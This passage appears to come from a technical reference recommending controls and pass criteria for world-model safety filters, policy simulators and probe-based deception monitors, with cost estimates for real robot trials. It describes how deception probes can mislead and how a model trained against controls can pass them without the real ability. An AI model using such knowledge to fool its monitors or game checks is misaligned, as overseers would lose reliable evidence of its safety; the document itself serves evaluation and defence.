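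The studies by Heidari and colleagues, Kong and Li, and Gupta and colleagues include relevant controls for language-model probes. But these are research studies, so they aren't evidence of which controls AI companies run before they rely on a monitor.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common test for video models that resembles a same-state fork: change one action or physical property, then check that the right things change and everything else stays the same. For important decisions, it also calls for clear limits on where a model may be used, continuous comparison of the model's predictions with reality, and a fallback. Google DeepMind suggests combining large-scale tests in simulation with careful, small-scale tests on real robots, but neither proposal sets a pass mark.

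### Recommended requirements

The requirements below are this reference's own recommendations. The team should set every limit and margin before running the tests.

| Use | Required controls | Situational controls | Pass criterion | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter | Collapse and overlap checks; safe and dangerous actions from the same state; random interventions at the same rate; delayed images | For new filter code, a simple system with known unsafe states | Tells safe from dangerous actions on new hazards; prevents clearly more failures than random interventions; keeps failures and unfinished tasks within set limits, including with delayed images | Don't count the filter as a safeguard; keep physical limits or human supervision |
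| Policy simulator | Actions altered to fail; known real failures; real trials of the best few policies | If outcomes are random, a search for rare accidents; after training in the simulator, new real trials | Shows altered actions failing and unaltered ones succeeding; reproduces a set share of known failures; picks a policy within a set margin of the best | Use it only to find possible problems; don't treat a clean result as evidence of safety |
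| Deception monitor | Matched negatives from new sources; shuffled labels; text-only baseline | If the team plans to change activations, ablation with a refitted probe and random directions; after a model update, frozen and refitted probes | Keeps missed lies and false alarms within set limits for each type of example; beats shuffled labels; beats the text baseline if the team claims to detect hidden deception | Use alarms only to choose answers for review; don't treat a low score as evidence of honesty |

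For a safety filter, the collapse and overlap checks detect hazards that are missing from the latent, and they need only recorded data with hazard labels. Comparing actions from the same state detects a filter that ignores actions. This is quick in a simulator but slow and possibly dangerous on a real robot. Random interventions detect a filter that is safe only because it interrupts often, and they roughly double the number of test episodes. Delayed images detect overconfidence, and a team can run this test with recorded motions, as Cao and Bansal did. The simple system is a positive control, such as the simulated car Nakamura and colleagues used, whose unsafe states they could calculate directly.

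Testing a simulator with altered actions reveals a bias towards success without using any robot time. Jeon and colleagues needed about 100 GPU-hours to evaluate all eight policies, so repeating the evaluation with altered actions should take about another 100. Testing the simulator on known failures reveals whether it misses real dangers, and this takes little work if the team has kept good records. Comparing it with real trials reveals whether it ranks the best policies wrongly, but those trials are expensive.

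The objection that controls take too much time is strongest for these real trials. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, or 25 trials per hour. At that rate, the roughly 580 trials needed to reliably tell an 80% success rate from a 70% one would take about 23 hours. Fewer trials may give inconclusive results. With 64 real episodes, Ariq and Ahmad's strict statistical method could confirm the best policy in only 13.2% of cases on one task and none on the other. A team that is just deciding which policy to try next can accept that uncertainty, but 23 hours of trials is a modest requirement when people could get hurt.

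For a deception monitor, matched negatives expose a probe that detects role-play, disobedience or another feature that often accompanies deception. Most of the work is writing and checking the examples. Shuffled labels expose results due to chance or to choosing the best of many probes. They take little compute because the team can save the activations once and retrain a small classifier many times. A text-only baseline exposes exaggerated claims about what the activations reveal, but it requires running or training a second classifier.

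Controls can raise false alarms too. For example, a world model may seem to ignore an action that has no visible effect, as in Subramanian's experiments. When a model fails a control, the team should run a closer test, such as a same-state fork, before discarding the model, and shouldn't rely on it in the meantime.

Developers may also train their models to pass these controls. This is fine if the model acquires the ability the control is meant to test. Chen and colleagues made their world models more accurate by adding actions the expert would never take. But a simulator trained on dropped objects might learn to show a drop whenever an action looks unusual. To detect this, a team can keep some kinds of failure out of the training data. *MiraBench* has six kinds of altered action, so developers could train on four and let someone outside the team test the model on the other two. Once developers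 have used the results to improve the model, those two are no longer a fair test, and the next version needs new ones.
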